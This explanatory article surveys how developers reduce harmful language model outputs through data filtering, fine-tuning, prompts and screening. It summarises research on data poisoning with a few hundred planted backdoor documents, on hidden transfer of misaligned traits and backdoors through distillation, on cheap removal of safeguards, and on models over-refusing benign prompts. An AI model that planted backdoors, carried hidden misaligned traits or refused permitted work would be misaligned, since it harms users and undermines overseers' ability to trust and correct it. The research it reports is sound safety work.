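# Controlling harmful language model outputs: training-time and input-time methods compared

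## How a language model is built and where its outputs can be steered

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The ability that lets a model draft a letter or explain a computer program also lets it produce insults, invented facts and instructions for crimes. Developers try to make such outputs rare with two groups of methods. Training-time methods change the model itself, through its training data or training objective. Input-time methods change, restrict or block the model's input without changing the model.

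### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the". The model might give "stove" a probability of 0.6 of coming next, "table" 0.2 and "shelf" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.1 over all the other tokens in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

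Two things determine the probabilities: the text so far, and the model's weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that stay fixed while it answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

p(answer | prompt, weights) = p(token 1 | prompt, weights) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1, weights) × …

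The vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for truth or harm. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, borrows the phrase "improv machines" to describe language models, which are very good at continuing a pattern but have no built-in way to check whether the result is correct or dangerous. In the standard design, the last step of the network also gives every token a probability above zero. A control method can therefore make a harmful answer very unlikely but does not normally make it impossible, so developers mostly measure how often harmful answers appear.

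### From raw text to a working product

Developers start building a language model by gathering text, largely from the web, removing duplicates and putting the rest into a uniform format. They can first influence outputs at this stage through data filtering, which means removing selected documents or tokens before any model is trained on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful content, private information and dangerous knowledge among the things developers try to remove.

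Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token of the collected text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the full development history of six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It pretrained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, far more than its developers could read. The team then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. This step, called mid-training, gives developers another chance to choose what the model is trained on.

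A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Its output is fluent and draws on a great deal of knowledge, but according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), it treats instructions as text to complete rather than as commands. If the prompt is a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, and a developer who wants it to decline certain requests includes polite refusals among the examples. In preference learning, the model learns from judgments about which of two or more answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgments to train a separate model that scores answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly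 on pairs of answers, without a scoring model.

Both steps take little compute next to pretraining. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, repeats the figures that Ouyang and colleagues gave in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3. SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and RLHF took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. Together, the two steps did the most to shape how the model responds to users but used under two percent as much compute as pretraining, although this figure leaves out the cost of the human labelers.

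The order of the steps varies. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning first, producing five specialist versions (for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention). It then merged their weights into one model and used SFT to fix the remaining gaps.

Once training ends, the weights stop changing and the developer builds a product around the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and content filters. The developer can influence outputs at this stage in two more ways. One is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the user's text in every conversation. The other is to screen what users send and block some requests before they reach the model, using a blocklist of forbidden phrases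 or a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful.

### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A developer can lower p(answer | prompt, weights), the probability of an answer, for harmful answers by changing either the prompt or the weights, and these methods can be sorted by which of the two they change. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, write the same expression more compactly, with one symbol for the learned weights and another for whatever text the model receives.

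| Method | When it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining or mid-training | Weights, through the data |
| Supervised fine-tuning | After pretraining | Weights, through example answers |
| Preference learning | After pretraining, usually after SFT | Weights, through comparisons of answers |
| System prompt | In every conversation | Prompt, by adding text |
| Prompt screening | At every request | Prompt, by blocking or rewriting it |

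Output filters and activation editing are neither training-time nor input-time methods. An output filter checks an answer the model has already produced and determines whether the user sees it. Activation editing changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and answer, leaving both the weights and the prompt unchanged.

There is disagreement about whether to focus on changing a model's weights or on intervening while it runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that safety depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of these in advance, so changes to the weights cannot by themselves guarantee behavior that depends on context. They conclude that something must also act while the model runs, and they prefer corrections to the activations. But whoever runs the model also controls everything that acts while it runs. In *Preventing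 AI Misuse*, a post from the GPT-4 period, Clifford points out that a person who downloads an open-weight model can often disable its filters and system prompt by changing a few lines of code. Changes to the weights are included in the download, but they may not last long. Clifford cites a test in which researchers undid the safety fine-tuning of several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200.

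The weights and the input also interact. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. It produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt included a request to be respectful, but Türkoğlu notes that this advantage disappeared without the request. The benefit of the training-time method therefore depended on the prompt, so a toxicity figure for a set of weights means little unless the prompts used to measure it are also reported.

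### Three kinds of harmful output

"Harmful" covers several kinds of failure, and a method that works on one may do nothing for another. Ji and colleagues distinguished three. The first is false information, such as a fluent but wrong answer about a medicine or an election that an ordinary user believes. The second is toxic or biased text, which can do harm without being false, as when a model insults a child or treats members of one religion with suspicion. The third is help with malicious acts, where the user intends the harm. The primer mentions homemade bombs, biological weapons, hacking, scams and disinformation.

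*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behavior. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. For example, it may know how to teach someone to make a bioweapon but still refrain.

Whether a model produces toxic text depends mainly on its propensity, or how readily it does so, because any model fluent enough to be useful has the vocabulary for insults. Useful help with a weapon also requires precise facts, so a model that lacks them can't provide it even if it agrees to every request. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to explain why data filtering had produced different results. They removed text on hazardous biology from the training data and obtained models that were durably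 ignorant of it, whereas two other teams that filtered out toxic and generally harmful text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while a propensity needs no such knowledge and can emerge without those documents. They offered this explanation as speculation, but it fits both sets of results.

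The line between the two is not sharp. A phishing email or a disinformation article is help with a malicious act, but writing one takes hardly any rare knowledge, so here too, whether the model writes it depends only on its propensity to comply. Knowledge can also reach the model through the prompt, the other term in the formula. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information missing from their weights when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

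False information comes partly from missing knowledge and partly from a model's propensity to answer anyway, which is why the K2 Team trained its model to abstain. Fine-tuning can reduce the problem but doesn't come close to eliminating it. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT added unsupported material in 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

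*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models take unsafe actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety across the models it compared. This gives little reason to expect propensities to improve by themselves as models become more capable.

### How to tell whether a method works

Researchers use four main measures. The oldest is a toxicity score. A classifier scores each output by how likely it is to be toxic, and researchers report the average score or the share of outputs above some threshold. For years the usual classifier was Perspective API, a free service from Google, but according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will remain active only until December 31, 2026. Later studies will need a different classifier, and their scores will not be directly comparable with the older ones.

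For malicious use, the central measure is the rate of harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. In the chat tests of *K2-Horizon*, which covered 88 tasks and 16,458 answers per model, another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded the answers. On requests that the model should refuse, the grader first identified what harmful content the answer contained and only then compared it with the request. This order guards against marking a refusal as harmful because the question was alarming, or marking a compliant answer as safe because it opens with a disclaimer. The prompts were fixed in advance, and each model received each prompt once. The K2 Team warns that such scores are probably optimistic, because a determined person would reword the request and try again.

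Over-refusal, the rate at which a model declines harmless requests, measures the opposite error. Tidler, Prunty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more capability never hurts a model's chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity has an ideal range and a model can fail by being above or below it. The largest K2-Horizon model was too cautious on hard tests, wrongly declining roughly half of the prompts in two collections of benign prompts designed to look dangerous.

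The remaining measure is loss of general ability, which researchers assess with ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning or translation before and after the intervention. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training recovered part of the loss, but scores on translation and some other tasks stayed lower.

Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. A model can get perfect toxicity and compliance scores by declining every request, or avoid over-refusal entirely by agreeing to everything. Real models show less extreme versions of this trade-off. The largest K2-Horizon model and its predecessor, K2-V2, had the same average safety score of 0.901 on a scale where 1 is best, but K2-V2 was better at withstanding attempts to get around its safeguards (0.967 against 0.918) and much worse on over-refusal (0.637 against 0.800). The K2 Team commented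 that "Neither single number should be read as 'safer'". K2-V2 also scored higher for neutrality on leading questions about politics and public figures in the United Arab Emirates, largely because it refused 29.5 percent of the questions outright and refusals counted as balanced.

Refusal results depend on the setting as well as the measure. In the chat tests, the largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 on refusing openly harmful requests. As an agent with tools, on a different set of tasks, it fully refused only 58.2 percent of direct malicious requests, and it declined none of the 57 harmless ones.

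A model can also appear safe because it is less capable. On one set of harmful web-browsing tasks, the smallest model in the family, with 0.9 billion weights, gave no meaningful help in 90 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for the flagship. The K2 Team suspects that in some of these cases the small model was unable to operate the browser rather than refusing to help.

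## Why a very large training set cannot be cleaned by hand

People cannot clean a very large training set by reading all of it and removing whatever is harmful, because there is far too much to read. The research corpus that O'Brien and colleagues filtered in 2025 held more than 400 million documents. At one minute per document, reading them would take about 6.7 million hours, or 3,300 working years of 2,000 hours each.

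One minute per document is also optimistic. The models trained on this corpus processed 550 billion tokens, or roughly 1,400 tokens (about 1,000 English words) per document. Most adults need around four minutes to read that much, so the total is about 13,000 working years.

This corpus was small by the standards of 2026. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, about 27 times as many. If the documents had the same average length, there would be 11 billion, and skimming each for one minute would take about 90,000 working years. Ten thousand people working full time would need nine years, by which time the model would be long obsolete. Ji and colleagues noted in 2023 that even developers generally lack a full view of what their training data contains.

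### What developers do instead of reading

The least ambitious alternative to reading everything is an audit, in which people read a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen documents contain nothing harmful, the auditors can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 documents in the whole corpus are harmful. In a corpus of 400 million documents, almost 400,000 could still be harmful. An audit estimates how much harmful text the corpus contains, but it doesn't locate the harmful documents outside the sample.

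A blocklist can cover the whole corpus because searching for the listed words takes very little computing power and needs no labeled examples. But it ignores context. A word for a body part may appear in both an insult and a hospital leaflet, and a threat may consist entirely of ordinary words.

A classifier can take context into account. People label a small set of documents as harmful or harmless, a model learns to predict their labels, and the developer runs it on the remaining documents. With 40,000 labeled examples and 400 million documents, there is one human judgment for every 10,000 documents. Because a classifier takes more computation than a word search, developers often combine the two. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of about 6,000 terms to approve roughly 90 percent of documents and sent the rest to a small classifier. The two steps together added less than one percent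 to the computation.

### Why labelers disagree

A classifier can only be as consistent as the labels it learns from, and people often disagree about what is harmful. A detailed description of injuries that guards inflicted on a prisoner is abusive on a forum that celebrates the violence, but legitimate in a witness statement to a tribunal, a manual for doctors who treat torture survivors, or a history of the war. The wording could be identical in all four places, and a labeler who sees only an extract may be unable to tell which one it came from.

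Two careful labelers can also disagree even when both see the whole document, because "harmful" may mean that the text was written to hurt someone, that it would upset a reader, or that a model trained on it would behave worse. The tribunal statement is upsetting but was not written to hurt anyone. A virology paper may help someone build a weapon without upsetting any reader. Written guidelines that settle such cases in advance make the labels more consistent, but the classifier then learns the guidelines' decisions, including the mistaken ones.

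Developers could ask several people to label each document and take the majority view, but this multiplies the cost. Ji and colleagues reported that labeling harmful content often damages workers' mental health.

Disagreement among labelers also makes a filter hard to evaluate, since recall and the false-positive rate are both measured against human labels. Suppose that 100 documents in a random sample of 100,000 are harmful, and that labelers wrongly mark one percent of the harmless ones as harmful. They will produce about 1,000 false labels, ten for every harmful document. A filter that correctly passed all of those harmless documents would score poorly on recall, because each one would be counted as a miss.

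### What a good filter leaves behind

Even with perfect labels, a filter that seems accurate makes many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the 400 million documents is harmful, and the filter has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate.

- Harmful documents: 400,000. The filter catches 380,000 and misses 20,000.
- Harmless documents: 399.6 million. The filter removes one percent of them, or about 4 million.
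- Share of removed documents that were harmful: 380,000 out of 4.38 million, or 8.7 percent.

So more than nine out of ten removed documents were harmless. This happens because the base rate, the share of all documents that are harmful, is low. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so mistakenly removing a small share of them accounts for more removals than catching most of the harmful ones. If 1 in 100 documents were harmful, about half of the documents the same classifier removed would be harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 were, about one in a thousand removed documents would be harmful.

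The developer can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also discards more harmless text. The table shows three threshold settings, with invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents lost | Harmful share of removals |
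|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 4,000 | 20 million | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 20,000 | 4 million | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 0.4 million | 44% |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Reducing both at once requires a better classifier, such as one trained on more labeled examples or on examples more similar to the text it will classify.

People can still correct some of the filter's mistakes. At the middle setting, reading the 4.38 million removed documents for one minute each would take about 36 working years, which a large company could afford. That would recover harmless documents, but it would not find the 20,000 harmful ones scattered among the 396 million that the filter passed. Those 20,000 are the ones that looked least like the labeled examples, such as text in a rare language, in code words or on a topic the labelers never saw.

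How much the lost documents matter depends on what was in them. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing around a tenth of their training data did little harm to scores on most general tests, and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. But these tests measure average ability, so they would barely show a loss concentrated in one kind of text.

### Who bears the errors

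False positives fall more heavily on some writers than on others. The best-known case is C4, a cleaned web crawl that Google built for training language models. Google dropped every page that contained a word on a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that the blocklist removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual.

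Classifiers can produce the same pattern. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that several methods of making a model less toxic also made it worse at handling African American English and text that names minority groups. They traced this to accidental correlations in the labeled data. If a group's name often appears in abusive examples, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that detoxification lowered toxicity scores but also reduced the models' coverage of text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects.

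These studies examined the blocklists and classifiers of their time, and later tools are better at using context. But Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared filtering strategies from more recent model development in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that removing harmful content still made groups vulnerable to discrimination more underrepresented in the data.

An overall error rate can hide this. Suppose one percent of the 400 million documents are in a particular dialect, and a filter wrongly removes 10 percent of those but only 0.9 percent of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is about 1 percent, but it removes 400,000 of the dialect's 4 million documents. A developer would see the difference only by measuring the rate separately for each group, which requires knowing each document's group.

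### Planted documents

Harmful documents can enter the corpus by accident, but someone can also plant them, which is called data poisoning. Much training data comes from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent, which would make the largest models the hardest to affect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to the training data. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In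 this study the behavior was harmless, as the model only produced gibberish. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a small number of planted documents. An auditor who read 10,000 random documents from a corpus of 400 million would have a 0.6 percent chance of finding any of 250 planted ones. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would need to read about 4.8 million documents, which would take 40 working years at one minute per document.

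The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not measure how many would get past a filter, and documents containing long runs of gibberish should be easier to catch than most. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, well below the largest current models. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. But the main result also held beyond gibberish, when the team planted examples in fine-tuning data to make an existing model comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples and much less on their share of the data.

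### Traits carried by harmless-looking text

A sufficiently good inspection could find what is wrong with a planted document, but text written by one model may pass on a trait to another without containing anything objectionable. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on text produced by another (the teacher), to make smaller models or transfer skills.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) named the effect subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, they told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before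 fine-tuning and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no comparable change.

The same thing happened with harmful behavior. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, and used it as the teacher. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Almost 10 percent of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, compared with less than 1 percent for students of well-behaved teachers. In another version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. The filter removed 56 percent of them, including every wrong answer and anything a judge model flagged as suspicious, but about 8 percent of the student's answers were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder.

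The evidence suggests that the filters did not miss a subtle clue in the text. When the researchers put the same examples into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change. The trait also generally failed to pass between models built on different base models, although a hidden meaning in the text should have carried over. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from those of an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

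The text carries information about the teacher's weights, and the student can use it because its own weights started in the same place. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect, and a simple case shows why it holds. Let the teacher differ from the shared starting weights by a small change t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the model's outputs on the training text. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jt. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJt. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, take the inner product of the two:

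t · JᵀJt = ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves partly toward the teacher unless Jt is zero. The argument does not depend on the subject of the text. But the theorem covers only one small step and does not give the size of the effect after ordinary training.

Later work found the effect in more kinds of text and for more traits. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teachers faithfully paraphrase given sentences, so the meaning was fixed in advance. A teacher that preferred dolphins raised its student's preference for them by 19 percentage points, and by 18 points even when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reported the effect in eight new tasks, again with large differences.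 Through summaries, a preference for whales passed to the student almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred more complicated behavior. One teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. Its student, trained only on number sequences, did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. Another student learned to cheat at chess from a teacher's numbers and tried to in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Both students trained on their teacher's probabilities for each token, which hold more information than the text itself. With text alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many examples and reached 17 percent at best. For a new skill, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, text transferred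 only the answer format.

### Is subliminal learning a side effect of one training technique?

Most of these experiments on open-weight models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, called the adapter. This limits the kinds of change the model can learn, though a higher-rank adapter allows a wider range. Full fine-tuning can change all of the weights.

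Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that LoRA is responsible for subliminal learning. In their experiments, the effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ones, declined again at high ones and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended heavily on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, one student model named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behavior.

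Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found subliminal learning only under low-rank training. Their explanation is that a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in roughly one direction, and a student model trained on the resulting text learns a similar shift. Traits that no single direction could produce did not transfer. Full fine-tuning still passed on the shift itself, but more weakly and less consistently.

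The strongest evidence against Nief and colleagues' claim comes from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved cats, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. Two fully fine-tuned students raised the share of cat pictures by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 9.9 points for students trained with LoRA. The experiment tested only one trait and one prompt, and it measured pictures instead of answers, but it shows that the effect can survive full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues' strongest results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not disclose its method, so nobody outside the company can check whether those results support or contradict the claim.

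The effect also depends on the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the original effect in Qwen, but found a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. Some students became less likely to name the teacher's favorite animal. Together, the results suggest that LoRA makes subliminal learning stronger and easier to produce but isn't strictly necessary for it. Even if subliminal learning occurred only with LoRA, it would matter in practice because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services.

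The risk to a web-scale pretraining corpus is less clear. These language-model experiments fine-tuned an existing model on text from a single teacher, usually one with the same base model, whereas web text comes from people and many unrelated models. The experiments more closely resemble a developer using one version of a model to write training data for the next.

Such a developer can look for the trait in places other than the text. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how far training moved a student toward a known trait and penalized movement beyond a set limit. This cut malicious responses from 29.55 to 6.45 percent with little loss of accuracy on the main task, but the developer must know which trait to guard against. Amjith and colleagues instead compared a trained student's weight changes with the internal representations of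 12,688 English words. For all 30 students in the main test, the hidden trait ranked among the top ten words, although the method did much worse when the teacher hated the animal or color. Cloud and colleagues recommend recording where data and models come from. Because the effect mostly requires a shared base model, a developer who knows which model wrote a text can detect a risk that isn't visible in the text itself.

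## What filtering the training data changes in the finished model

An imperfect filter can still change a model a great deal. To measure the change, researchers pretrain one model on the full corpus and another on a filtered version, keep everything else the same, and compare the two. These experiments take a lot of computing power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used about 20,000 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-weight model in *Alignment Pretraining*. Most of the evidence therefore comes from models much smaller than commercial ones, often with a single training run per setting. This evidence shows that filtering can remove specialized knowledge, at least until someone trains the model further or puts the missing facts in the prompt. Filtering less reliably reduces propensities such as toxicity and harmful compliance, and it sometimes increases them.

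### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues wanted an open-weight model that would know little about biological weapons even after others downloaded it and trained it further. They built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology. They flagged any document that contained two or more of these terms, and a classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents could then clear the harmless ones.

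The team pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on three versions of the data. The baseline kept every document. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every suspect document, or 8.42 percent of documents in pretraining and 9.36 percent in mid-training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it used the classifier and removed only 4.96 percent.

The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but tends to go with expertise in biological weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25 percent, but always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions that never showed the model the options together.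 For each question, they computed the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. On this version the filtered models did no better than guessing, although their general scores had barely fallen.

A fine-tuning method called circuit breaking gave similar results at first. It trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations while harmless text leaves them unchanged. When the team trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly failed, but the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The team then trained on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with fine-tuning safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps. This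 is probably because fine-tuning leaves the knowledge in the weights and only blocks its use, so a little training removes the block, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the filtered models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the rewritten documents to the mid-training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

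Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering reduced accuracy on questions about these weapons by 33 percent relative to chance. The raw scores were 33.7 percent without filtering and 30.8 percent with it. Because guessing would score 25 percent, the team counted only the part above that:

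(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The filter removed a third of the measurable knowledge, but the unfiltered model had very little of it to begin with. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The team did not test whether further training would restore what the filter had removed.

The Anthropic study also shows that a classifier's accuracy on test examples is a poor predictor of its effect on a model. The most accurate classifier that Chen and colleagues compared was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions about what to flag. Yet when they added it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The test examples were synthetic, and the team suspects that real web documents differ too much from them.

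### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject from training data. A page about farming may contain two sentences about a disease, and a document filter must either keep those sentences or discard the whole page. Even short fragments can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages.

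Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge without damaging knowledge of biology. A small classifier scored each token using the text on both sides of it, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text as context, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

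Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much less computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss (average prediction error) on medical text. If the unfiltered model needs one-thirtieth as much, filtering has slowed learning 30-fold. For models with 1.8 billion weights, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as they get larger.

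Token filtering acts directly on prediction error, so that measure favors it. For this reason, the researchers also tested the models on medical exams. On two of them, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on subjects less related to medicine. When asked health questions in ordinary language, the filtered models often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

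The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of training from scratch. Someone who wants to restore the knowledge can instead start from the finished model and train it only on medical text, so restoring it need not take 7,000 times as much work. When Rathi and Radford did this with their largest models, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as it did after a leading unlearning method, a type of fine-tuning meant to erase knowledge. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as after unlearning.

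### How much further training brings the knowledge back

Filtering leaves the removed documents unused, but a developer can also train against them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the corpus and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, with w for the weights and η for the step size, the two kinds of step are:

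ordinary step: w ← w − η × gradient of the loss on retained text

suppression step: w ← w + cη × gradient of the loss on removed text

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it for retained text makes the model better at predicting that text, and adding it for medical text makes the model worse at predicting medical text. The number c sets the strength of this suppression.

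Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted unseen articles as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion weights, the model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one novel. The model with suppression needed 2.09 million, more than 20 times as many. At 113 million weights, the smallest size tested, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. Suppression also did some harm to performance on biology, but little to performance on general text. Further training equal to 0.01 percent of pretraining was enough to undo even the stronger protection.

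The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, led a similar test on protein models. These read and predict chains of amino acids instead of words, and their developers usually release the weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. On one task, predicting how a mutation affects a protein, filtered models improved with size only 36 percent as much as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one GPU and cost $47 to $79.

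The published verdicts on filtering seem to conflict because the two teams judged it by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, which cost even less to undo, and called their models' resistance state of the art. Maiwald and colleagues asked whether a determined person could afford to undo it, and concluded that filtering is "not durable". Both teams were describing similar sums of money. Maiwald and colleagues also priced the attack that O'Brien and colleagues had used, at about $50 for one run.

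| Study and method | Weights | What the filter removed | What counts as recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, document filtering | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | Answering test questions | Resisted for up to 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical articles | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | Medicine | Predicting medical articles | 2.09 million tokens |
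| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

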